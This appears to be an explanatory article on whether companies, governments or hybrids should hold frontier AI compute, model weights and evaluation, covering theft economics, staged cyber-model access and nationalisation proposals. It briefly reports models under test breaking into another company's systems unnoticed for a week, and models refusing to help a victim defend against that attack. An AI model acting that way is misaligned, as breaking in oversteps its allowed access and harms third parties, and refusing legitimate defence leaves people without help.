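# Commercial, public and hybrid control of frontier AI compute, model weights and evaluation

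## Compute, weights and evaluation: who holds them, and how profit can conflict with safety

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build and run them with compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them, and the cloud services that rent out the chips. Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run or modify the model. Evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, to learn what it can do and whether its developer's safeguards hold. In late 2026, private companies hold most of the compute, the weights and the test results.

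Whether companies should hold frontier AI compute, model weights and evaluation is a dispute about custody, meaning physical and legal control of all three together with the duty to keep them safe. Some capabilities of frontier models would hurt people if they reached the wrong hands, and the companies that hold them depend on revenue. The central question is whether the public can trust these companies with such capabilities, and whether public bodies would do any better.

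### How the three differ as things to control

Compute is easier to monitor than weights or evaluation. The standard account, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives four reasons. First, a large AI data centre is hard to hide, because its tens of thousands of chips draw tens of megawatts and fill a building the size of several football fields. Second, its owner can shut a user out, if necessary by cutting the power, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Third, anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Fourth, a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making the most advanced chips. The paper compares compute to uranium. AI companies' chip fleets have grown considerably since it appeared. OpenAI's drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing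 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The analogy is imperfect. An operator could put a data centre underground, or one day spread a training run over many smaller sites, and a satellite photograph does not reveal which models are running inside. Someone has to ask the owner, so *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies act as record keepers and enforcers. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance also halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. If anything like that continues, a legal limit set in computing power will become less effective unless regulators keep lowering it.

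Weights, unlike compute, can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, and the original stays where it was. A developer can guard them while they stay on its own servers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard them as a discrete object that an organisation can centralise and secure. They contrast weights with the know-how behind the model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. That know-how is a fourth asset, and transferring the weights to government custody would leave most of it where it is now.

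A company that hosts its own model can monitor usage, cut off abusers, update safeguards or withdraw the model, but it loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. Some developers deliberately accept this loss and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Researchers, small firms and speakers of neglected languages gain a lot from such releases. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Their view has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself.

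Outsiders can use the results of an evaluation only if they believe them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think the public is right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". What developers publish seldom shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing everything would not solve this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret. This explains the interest in third-party evaluators, which are commercial, non-profit or public organisations outside the developer that test its models or practices. An embedded evaluator goes further and places its staff inside the developer, with access to internal systems and people.

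Even honest outside evaluators have trouble convincing others of their findings. Developers change their systems constantly, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Publishing the test questions would let others check the work, but it would also spoil the test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026), Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI explains that models "overfit" to widely circulated questions. Evaluators therefore have to ask others to trust a test they may not see. Funding can also make evaluators harder to trust. Gray Swan (2026), a testing company in Pittsburgh, does private evaluations for AI laboratories and pays for its public ones itself, under a published conflict-of-interest policy.

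### Dual use, and what proliferation means for a file

A dual-use capability can serve both protective and harmful purposes. The usual example is finding software flaws, which a defender can patch and an intruder can exploit. Chemistry is also dual-use. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with the US government's testing centre. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave FedScoop the example of protein synthesis, where the same process can make a good material or a bad one. When Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the questions, the models mostly answered even the ones they had recognised as dual-use, and their willingness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit.

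The two uses differ in the user's purpose, which inspecting the weights cannot reveal. Much safety practice therefore concerns who can use a model. Staged access, for instance, means giving a powerful model first, or only, to selected users. It works as long as someone hosts the model and controls access to it.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it, by sale, theft, release or copying. Unlike stealing enriched uranium, copying a weights file leaves nothing missing from the inventory, and the thief can pass copies to many others. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can remove a model's safeguards, and Tse and colleagues point out that one person who does this can share the stripped version with everybody else. Some capability can spread even without the file, through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to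 imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

Tse and colleagues, however, think the largest open models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced groups, because running and adapting them takes serious hardware and skill. The hardware may be less of a barrier than this suggests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimated in 2024 that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which are far harder to detect than a training cluster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. It also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, someone who steals a closed model's weights gains a lead of some months over people who wait for a comparable open model, and nobody knows how much harm they could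 do in that time.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts compute in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its figures cover the developers and data-centre owners in the table below, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives its total for chip sales. The two most important government institutes for testing are UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with developers, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives its record to May 2026. By October 2026 the US government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most of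 the literature uses the older name. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

| Holder | What it holds | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI) | Weights, internal test results, the use of compute | OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (Epoch AI) |
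| Cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle) | Most of the world's AI chips | 71% of tracked AI compute at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Chip makers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei) | The supply of new chips | More than 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026 (The Decoder) |
| Government institutes (CAISI, UK AISI) | Test results, and models on loan from developers | More than 40 evaluations by CAISI up to May 2026 (NIST) |
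| Commercial and non-profit evaluators (Gray Swan, Scale AI, METR) | Test questions, attack methods, results | More than 23,000 people in Gray Swan's network of red-teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses (Gray Swan's own count) |

The table's rows overlap more than they appear to. Google develops models, rents out data centres and designs its own chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits it with about a quarter of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the weights they are responsible for run largely on other companies' machines. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

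Governments hold much less. The United States, Britain and the European Union have paid for public supercomputers for AI research, but their testers have access to frontier models because developers agree to it. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that the tests can be thorough. An evaluator can therefore hold a more dangerous model than the one on sale. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them, and that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

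### How a careful company can still buy too little security

A company has its own reasons to guard its weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief could use it to compete with the company or embarrass it. The conflict of interest is over how much security to buy, because the company's own losses may justify less than the total harm from a theft would. Developers bear only part of the potential losses from the risks they create, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the rest fall on people who have no say in the security budget. A small mathematical model, in which every number is invented, illustrates the effect.

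Suppose the holder of a weights file spends s on security, and the chance that somebody steals the file is

p(s) = 0.2 · exp(−s/k), where k = $100 million.

With no spending the chance is 20%, and each further $100 million removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. If a theft would cost the holder L, the holder does best to minimise s + p(s)L, the security bill plus the expected loss. That total is lowest where one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which is where (0.2L/k) · exp(−s/k) = 1. Solving for s gives

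s* = k · ln(0.2L/k)

and putting this back into p(s) leaves a chance of theft of k/L. (If L is below $500 million the logarithm is negative, and the holder spends nothing.) The risk that remains therefore depends on how dear security is and on how much the holder stands to lose.

Suppose a theft would cost the firm $5 billion in lost sales and reputation, and would cost society as a whole $500 billion. The last column is the remaining risk multiplied by the cost to society.

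| Loss the holder takes into account | Best spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (the firm's own) | about $230 million | 2% | $10 billion |
| $50 billion (everything the firm owns) | about $461 million | 0.2% | $1 billion |
| $500 billion (the social loss) | about $691 million | 0.02% | $100 million |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row would cost a firm another $461 million but cut its own expected loss by only $99 million, from $100 million to $1 million. A firm in the top row therefore has a financial reason to stay there and isn't being careless. For society, the same spending would remove $9.9 billion of expected harm.

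Making the firm liable for all the damage would align its costs with society's, but a firm cannot pay more than it has. A firm with assets of $50 billion loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $50 billion or $500 billion, so it stops at the middle row, with a risk ten times too high. Even this capped liability removes nine-tenths of the expected harm, but only if a court can trace the harm back to the stolen file, which is doubtful when anyone can copy and alter the weights. If the court has a one-in-ten chance of tracing the harm, the firm's expected loss from a theft falls to about $9.5 billion ($5 billion of its own, plus a tenth of the remaining $45 billion). It then spends about $294 million and leaves a risk of roughly 1%.

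Security improves in steps rather than along the model's smooth curve, which is why specialists sort it into levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects some of the work, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years whatever the budget. Strict security also slows researchers down, a drawback that s leaves out. Attackers respond to defences and pick the weakest target, so one firm's $691 million achieves little if a rival with an equally capable model spends $50 million. The model also covers only theft, which the firm and the public both want to prevent, though to different degrees. Their interests conflict more sharply over sale and release, because the firm earns money by spreading access and a worrying test result can prevent a launch.

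The largest omission concerns the alternative to the firm. The formula applies equally to a public official, who does not bear the $500 billion loss either. The official stands to lose a job, a reputation and perhaps part of an agency's budget. If those count for as much in the decision as $5 billion does for the firm, the state will also spend $230 million and accept a 2% risk. A government might have a lower k, since it has classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack. If k is halved to $50 million, a holder with $5 billion at stake spends $150 million and reduces the risk to 1%, still a hundred times what the social loss would justify at that k. Mixed ownership adds a difficulty, which *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) treats as obvious. Once the state is a shareholder, it has a reason to be lenient with the company in investigations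 and liability cases.

### The three positions and what divides them

One position would leave compute, weights and most testing with the companies, subject to ordinary law and to voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord, a one-page document that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Another would move them into national or international public ownership. Under a hybrid position, private bodies would do the work under a public licence that the state could revoke. The distinction between private and public ownership is already becoming less clear. Kalash cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake.

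In the model's terms, defenders of company control must assume either that firms already face a very large L, through their customers and reputations, or that they are so much better at security that k is small under their control. Advocates of public ownership must assume that officials would act as though the social loss were their own. Supporters of licensing assume that the threat of losing a licence can influence a firm more than a damages claim it could never pay.

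Much of this can be checked against evidence. We can ask whether companies have kept their safety commitments once doing so cost them money, whether evaluators can stay independent of the companies they examine, and whether government evaluators do better. We can also ask who has protected files like model weights from theft, who has released them too soon, and whether chip makers and cloud companies will turn away paying customers. Uranium enrichment companies have sold a dual-use technology under state supervision for decades, so their record on proliferation is relevant. Another question is what a government might do if it controlled compute, weights and evaluation.

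## The case for leaving control with companies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues against public control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He was responding to the many proposals for public ownership that came after Anthropic decided in April to keep its model Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. Thierer separates "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, from "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He rejects both because they assume that AI is "too important to be left to competitive markets and decentralized experimentation". If AI does cause problems, he would rather use broad taxes or rules that apply to every industry.

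NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, calls government shareholdings a "Trojan horse for partial nationalization". Some politicians also resist controls lighter than shareholdings. In testimony to a House hearing, Thierer cited Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, who vetoed a major AI bill and told his state's privacy regulator that it had "overstepped". Support from the Trump administration is less certain, since Thierer mentions reports that senior officials have discussed shareholdings with Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

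### Engineers and rivals

A developer is usually the first to learn what its model can do. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, a preprint from a Toronto company, uses the term "frontier-provider sovereignty" for the view that this knowledge should give the developer authority. The developer knows the training process and the warning signs, so it can hold back a release before a dangerous capability spreads.

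Mythos Preview is the best example of a company acting sooner than a regulator could. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in a few weeks. They included some in every major operating system and web browser, and one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic then restricted the model on its own initiative, while a regulator would first have had to learn of the capability and write a rule about it. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which proposes that independent bodies decide who gets access, acknowledges that developers classify their own models quickly and that legal thresholds are slow and coarse.

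The case for company control depends on companies noticing danger as well as reacting to it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). It then paused some training for two weeks and tightened its isolation and monitoring. A government inspector without access to OpenAI's systems would probably not have noticed sooner, so this failure is a better argument for embedded evaluators than for public ownership.

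Thierer himself emphasises competition. He describes markets as a discovery process in which rival firms try different ideas and the bad ones fail, whereas under nationalisation officials would have to choose which technical solutions to develop. The same reasoning applies to safety, since companies will try different safeguards and one company's bad judgment does not bind the others. Hugging Face benefited from this when Anthropic's models refused to help against the attack and it turned to an open-source Chinese model instead.

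Having several holders protects the public against outages, poor decisions and abuse of power, because the other holders carry on, but it also gives attackers more targets to choose from. In the security model of the previous section, a firm with $5 billion at stake accepted a 2% chance that somebody would steal its weights. If five such firms hold equally capable models, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and one theft is enough to spread the capability. In this example, competition would reduce the risk of proliferation only if it cut each firm's chance of theft by more than roughly a factor of five.

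### What punishes a careless company

Defenders of private control say that carelessness already costs a company money, because customers leave after a breach, insurers raise premiums and victims sue. Thierer's testimony quotes the view that data-security and other existing laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

Each of these penalties works only under certain conditions. Customers must be able to see carelessness before they buy, and must care about harm to strangers as well as to themselves. Insurers must be able to price a kind of disaster for which they have no claims history. Courts must be able to trace the harm to a firm that can pay for it.

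Customers also discourage caution. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users complained about the wait when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. A company's reputation probably matters more to banks and hospitals, which have their own data to lose, than to subscribers who want the newest model. But the people whom a stolen or misused model would hurt most may not be customers.

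### The state as a holder

Thierer thinks the history of government control over information technology shows dangers for speech and freedom as well as for innovation. In a recent example, Anthropic received an export control directive on 12 June 2026 covering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern behind it. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations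 with the government's approval.

With a single letter, the government thus took a defensive tool away from everyone who relied on it. It did so without owning a share of the company or a copy of the weights, and private custody did not stop it. Private ownership can restrain the state only if companies can contest such orders and courts are willing to hear the challenges quickly. The best argument for company control here is that the public learned of the order. Anthropic disclosed when the order arrived, whom it covered and how little explanation came with it. A government department that held the same model could have withdrawn it without saying anything, and would have needed no power beyond ownership to do so.

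### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Staged access is the companies' own method of non-proliferation. Anthropic announced its version, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Its eleven named outside partners were the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the device maker Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

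On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose them after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the recipients.

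Staged access was meant to gain time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By then its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part of the work. If a flaw is still unpatched when a rival releases a similar model, attackers may use that model to find and exploit it. Staged access therefore works only if defenders patch the flaws before rivals catch up, and if no member of the programme leaks or abuses its access in the meantime.

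At first the main protection was limiting access to a list of members. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such cyber capabilities to everyone. By 12 June it had customers for Fable 5, from the family of models it developed to offer Mythos-level capabilities more widely, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for weaker ones than it had wanted. Outsiders cannot tell which from its announcements, and this is the weakness of leaving the decision with the people who know most.

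Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. The public gets the version with stricter safeguards, and vetted organisations get the other. An account setting now determines who can use the dangerous functions.

### Who received Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI restricted some functions of Astra and sold the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level under the company's safety policy. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

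Only a small group of "alpha testers" received the full cyber functions. OpenAI told Forlini that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in its trusted access programme, but declined to name them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the ordinary version went first to organisations in that programme, called Daybreak, and then to paying ChatGPT users and developers.

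The ordinary version of Astra has several safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that automated systems monitor all of the model's tool use, such as running code. OpenAI admits that these safeguards also block some legitimate defensive work.

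A company's approval can greatly change what a user gets from its models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August test on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, and 2.0% for users in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is open only to the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Almost all the protection against misuse of that model therefore depends on OpenAI approving the right organisations and noticing if one misbehaves.

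Both companies have since turned their lists into application procedures. The table shows the tiers in late November and early December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

| Tier | Who can join | What approval allows | Review and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Decision in about two days; no default limit on users |
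| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack tests and exploit development | Two-week target; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Reviewed with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models | OpenAI decides |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on Astra; specialised cyber models | OpenAI decides; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

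Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team Access to provide evidence such as accreditation, published research or a redacted test report, and to confirm that they do background checks. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access.

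OpenAI has been slower to widen access than it first suggested. In September it said Daybreak Blue users would get access after the alpha testers. At the end of November, users with Blue approval were still subject to Astra's standard safeguards unless their organisation had Red approval.

### What restraint cost and earned

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Members who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Mythos 5.2 costs 68% less, at $8 and $40. Anthropic later offered another $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access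 program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI's comparable grants came to $10 million. OpenAI also delayed Astra by some weeks.

These figures don't measure the revenue the companies gave up. Neither company gave a figure for lost sales in its launch announcement, and a credit normally costs the seller less than its face value, because the seller pays only for the computing.

Companies could also make money from staged access. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved security firms can build its cyber models into products and services they sell. Anthropic sells a code-scanning product, Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. Security teams are good customers, and a model too dangerous for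 general sale would impress them. Staged access thus shows that companies will restrict a capability when they can still sell it to vetted buyers, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a capability they could not safely sell to anyone.

### Which defenders, and which countries

The main objection to company control is that nobody elected these companies. All eleven of Glasswing's named outside partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most countries still had no member after the June expansion. Wang calls the general problem "authority without consequence". A developer that turns down a hospital does not suffer when somebody breaks into the hospital's records. The hospital may be unable to find out why others were chosen over it, and OpenAI has not named the testers it admitted first. *MAIAM* would have national AI safety institutes or a similar independent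 body decide instead.

Anthropic replies that members of its programme maintain software that organisations around the world depend on, so a patch protects people far outside the programme. It intends to reach many more countries, and thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced tools. It has also suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might be best placed to run this work in the medium term. OpenAI puts more weight on how many defenders have access. Its *Daybreak* argues that defenders everywhere need "democratized access" before attackers find the same flaws.

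The point about patches holds for shared software such as browsers and operating systems. It applies much less to a tax office or water company that runs custom programs, which no outside member has any reason to scan. Wider access would help these organizations, but each new approval adds another chance of a leak, so OpenAI's answer increases the risk of proliferation in exchange for fairness.

A government would not necessarily choose more fairly. The June directive restricted access by nationality, and would have excluded a Canadian hospital's security team as well as a hostile intelligence service. Companies also no longer choose entirely alone, since the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid with that tier has to satisfy an American firm whose reviewers work with American officials, and the electricity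 company's customers have no vote over the firm or the officials.

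## The case for public ownership, national or international

Most countries forbid private ownership of weapons that can kill thousands of people, and supporters of public ownership think the most dangerous AI capabilities should be treated the same way. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the American journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some of his evidence comes from the industry's own staff, including Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills every human within a decade above 10%.

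Ackerman also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He reads the threshold as permission to kill 50. That reading seems unfair, since a law can punish smaller harms without blocking a release in advance. But his objection is to a company proposing how much risk strangers should run before anyone may stop it.

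Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes a calmer version of the case. He argues that past a certain level of capability, a company would be making decisions for all of humanity with little guarantee that others would benefit. Competition, shareholders and limited cash also push it to release quickly. Some AI company leaders partly agree. Futurism reports that Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better for a government to build artificial general intelligence, though he thought this unlikely. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

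A government can veto access to a dangerous model without owning it. Danger is therefore a good reason for public control but a weaker one for public ownership. Private contractors build fighter aircraft, for example, while governments decide who may buy them. The same model weights can find a flaw in a power grid's software and draft emails, so a state that took them over would acquire a large consumer business as well as a dangerous capability. The case for public ownership therefore depends largely on which assets the public body would own.

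| National proposal | What the public body would hold | What would stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The companies, with their weights and their leases on compute | Little or nothing at the frontier |
| State-run project | The weights and compute of its own programme | Any developer it does not absorb |
| Soft nationalisation | Legal powers over security, customers and exports | Shares, weights and compute |
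| Public developer | Its own data centres, data and models | All the existing developers |
| Public shareholding | Shares, with or without votes | Weights, compute and daily decisions |

### Taking over the companies

Ackerman wants the state to take the companies without paying for them. Some readers mistook his column for a call for a bailout, and one told him about the large payments France made to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he answers that the owners should be glad to get nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers.

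What the state would gain depends on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a state that seized them would get the weights, but it would still have to pay the cloud companies, and the staff could resign. Google's and Meta's models belong to much larger businesses, so the state could not take only the AI without first separating it from the rest.

A government could instead start its own project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. According to Belfield, the Manhattan Project drew on an account kept secret from the vice president, the cabinet and Congress, and its head had first claim on scarce materials. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no part in the decisions and got no access to the bomb after the war. Belfield ranks a national project as the most secure arrangement because a state can impose strict vetting,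 although the Manhattan Project employed Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. He ranks a national project last for peacefulness and resistance to misuse. Other states might expect the owner to use the system against them, and could respond by racing to build their own or by threatening force.

### Control by degrees

Under soft nationalisation, broadly defined, the state gains control of a company through security rules, contracts and export law without changing who owns its shares. Thierer used the term more narrowly, for government shareholdings and claims on profits. The state might begin by requiring reports on large training runs, then set security standards, then decide which customers a company may serve. Kalash thinks the process is well under way, and counts subsidies, dependence on government contracts and the allocation of compute as part of it.

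The export directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, shows how quickly this can work. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional security measures, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. Procurement works more slowly. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* reports that the White House has told national security agencies to speed up their use of commercial models. A developer that comes to depend on government contracts will find their terms hard to refuse.

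Extending government control by degrees is cheap and needs few new laws. But the weights stay on the company's servers and the company still depends on revenue, so the conflict of interest remains and officials have to catch each bad decision as it comes. An administration that imposes a restriction by letter can drop it the same way, perhaps as a favour. A government convinced that the danger was extreme could keep adding powers until the owners had little left to decide, possibly without ever holding a vote on whether to nationalise.

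### A public developer beside the private ones

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy group, wants the government to build AI itself. Its report *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposed publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and models, together with utility-style regulation of the private industry. The group worries that a government dependent on contractors could lose a critical service because a company's leadership disagreed with its policy, and the report mentions Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. The group also argues that a government with its own engineers could better judge what contractors were selling it.

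Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and has experience of government supercomputing, criticises the report in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He objects that most of the money would go on duplicating existing data centres and models, while the promised public benefits, such as work on poverty and disease, come from applications built on top of them. He also thinks the report ignores arrangements that work. The US Energy Department pays for national supercomputers, and contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, operate them. Much of the software behind AI is open source, so the government could help develop it now. On utility-style regulation, he argues that a power company is tied to its local customers, whereas an AI developer has competitors abroad and might move there.

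Lockwood doubts that a large technology company would ever withhold a service over politics, because the damage would outlast any one president. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026 made this claim less plausible, but his objection about duplication is more convincing.

Advocates of public AI often use the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, as a historical model. Kim recounts in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard* that it took shape after Congress refused to sell Henry Ford the government's factories at Muscle Shoals and lease him the dam. Advocates would provide a similar body with computing capacity, electricity, and models for fusion research, codebreaking and defence. For proliferation, however, such a developer would add another set of weights to guard without removing any of the others.

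### Public shares in private developers

OpenAI has discussed a 5% stake with the US government as part of a plan for every leading American developer to put 5% of its shares into a common fund. The fund would be modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, citing the Financial Times, describes the talks as "conceptual" after more than a year and says the plan could require an act of Congress. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its stake would be worth about $43 billion. Asianet Newsable describes the stake as a donation. President Trump confirmed the talks in June, but it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would join the plan.

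A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business so that the tax fell only on that part. Seven commissioners would manage the resulting sovereign wealth fund. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

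Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion and pay out 5% of that each year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Owners of the other half of the shares would receive dividends at the same rate, so the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, and it spent $2.22 for every dollar it took in. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not profitable.

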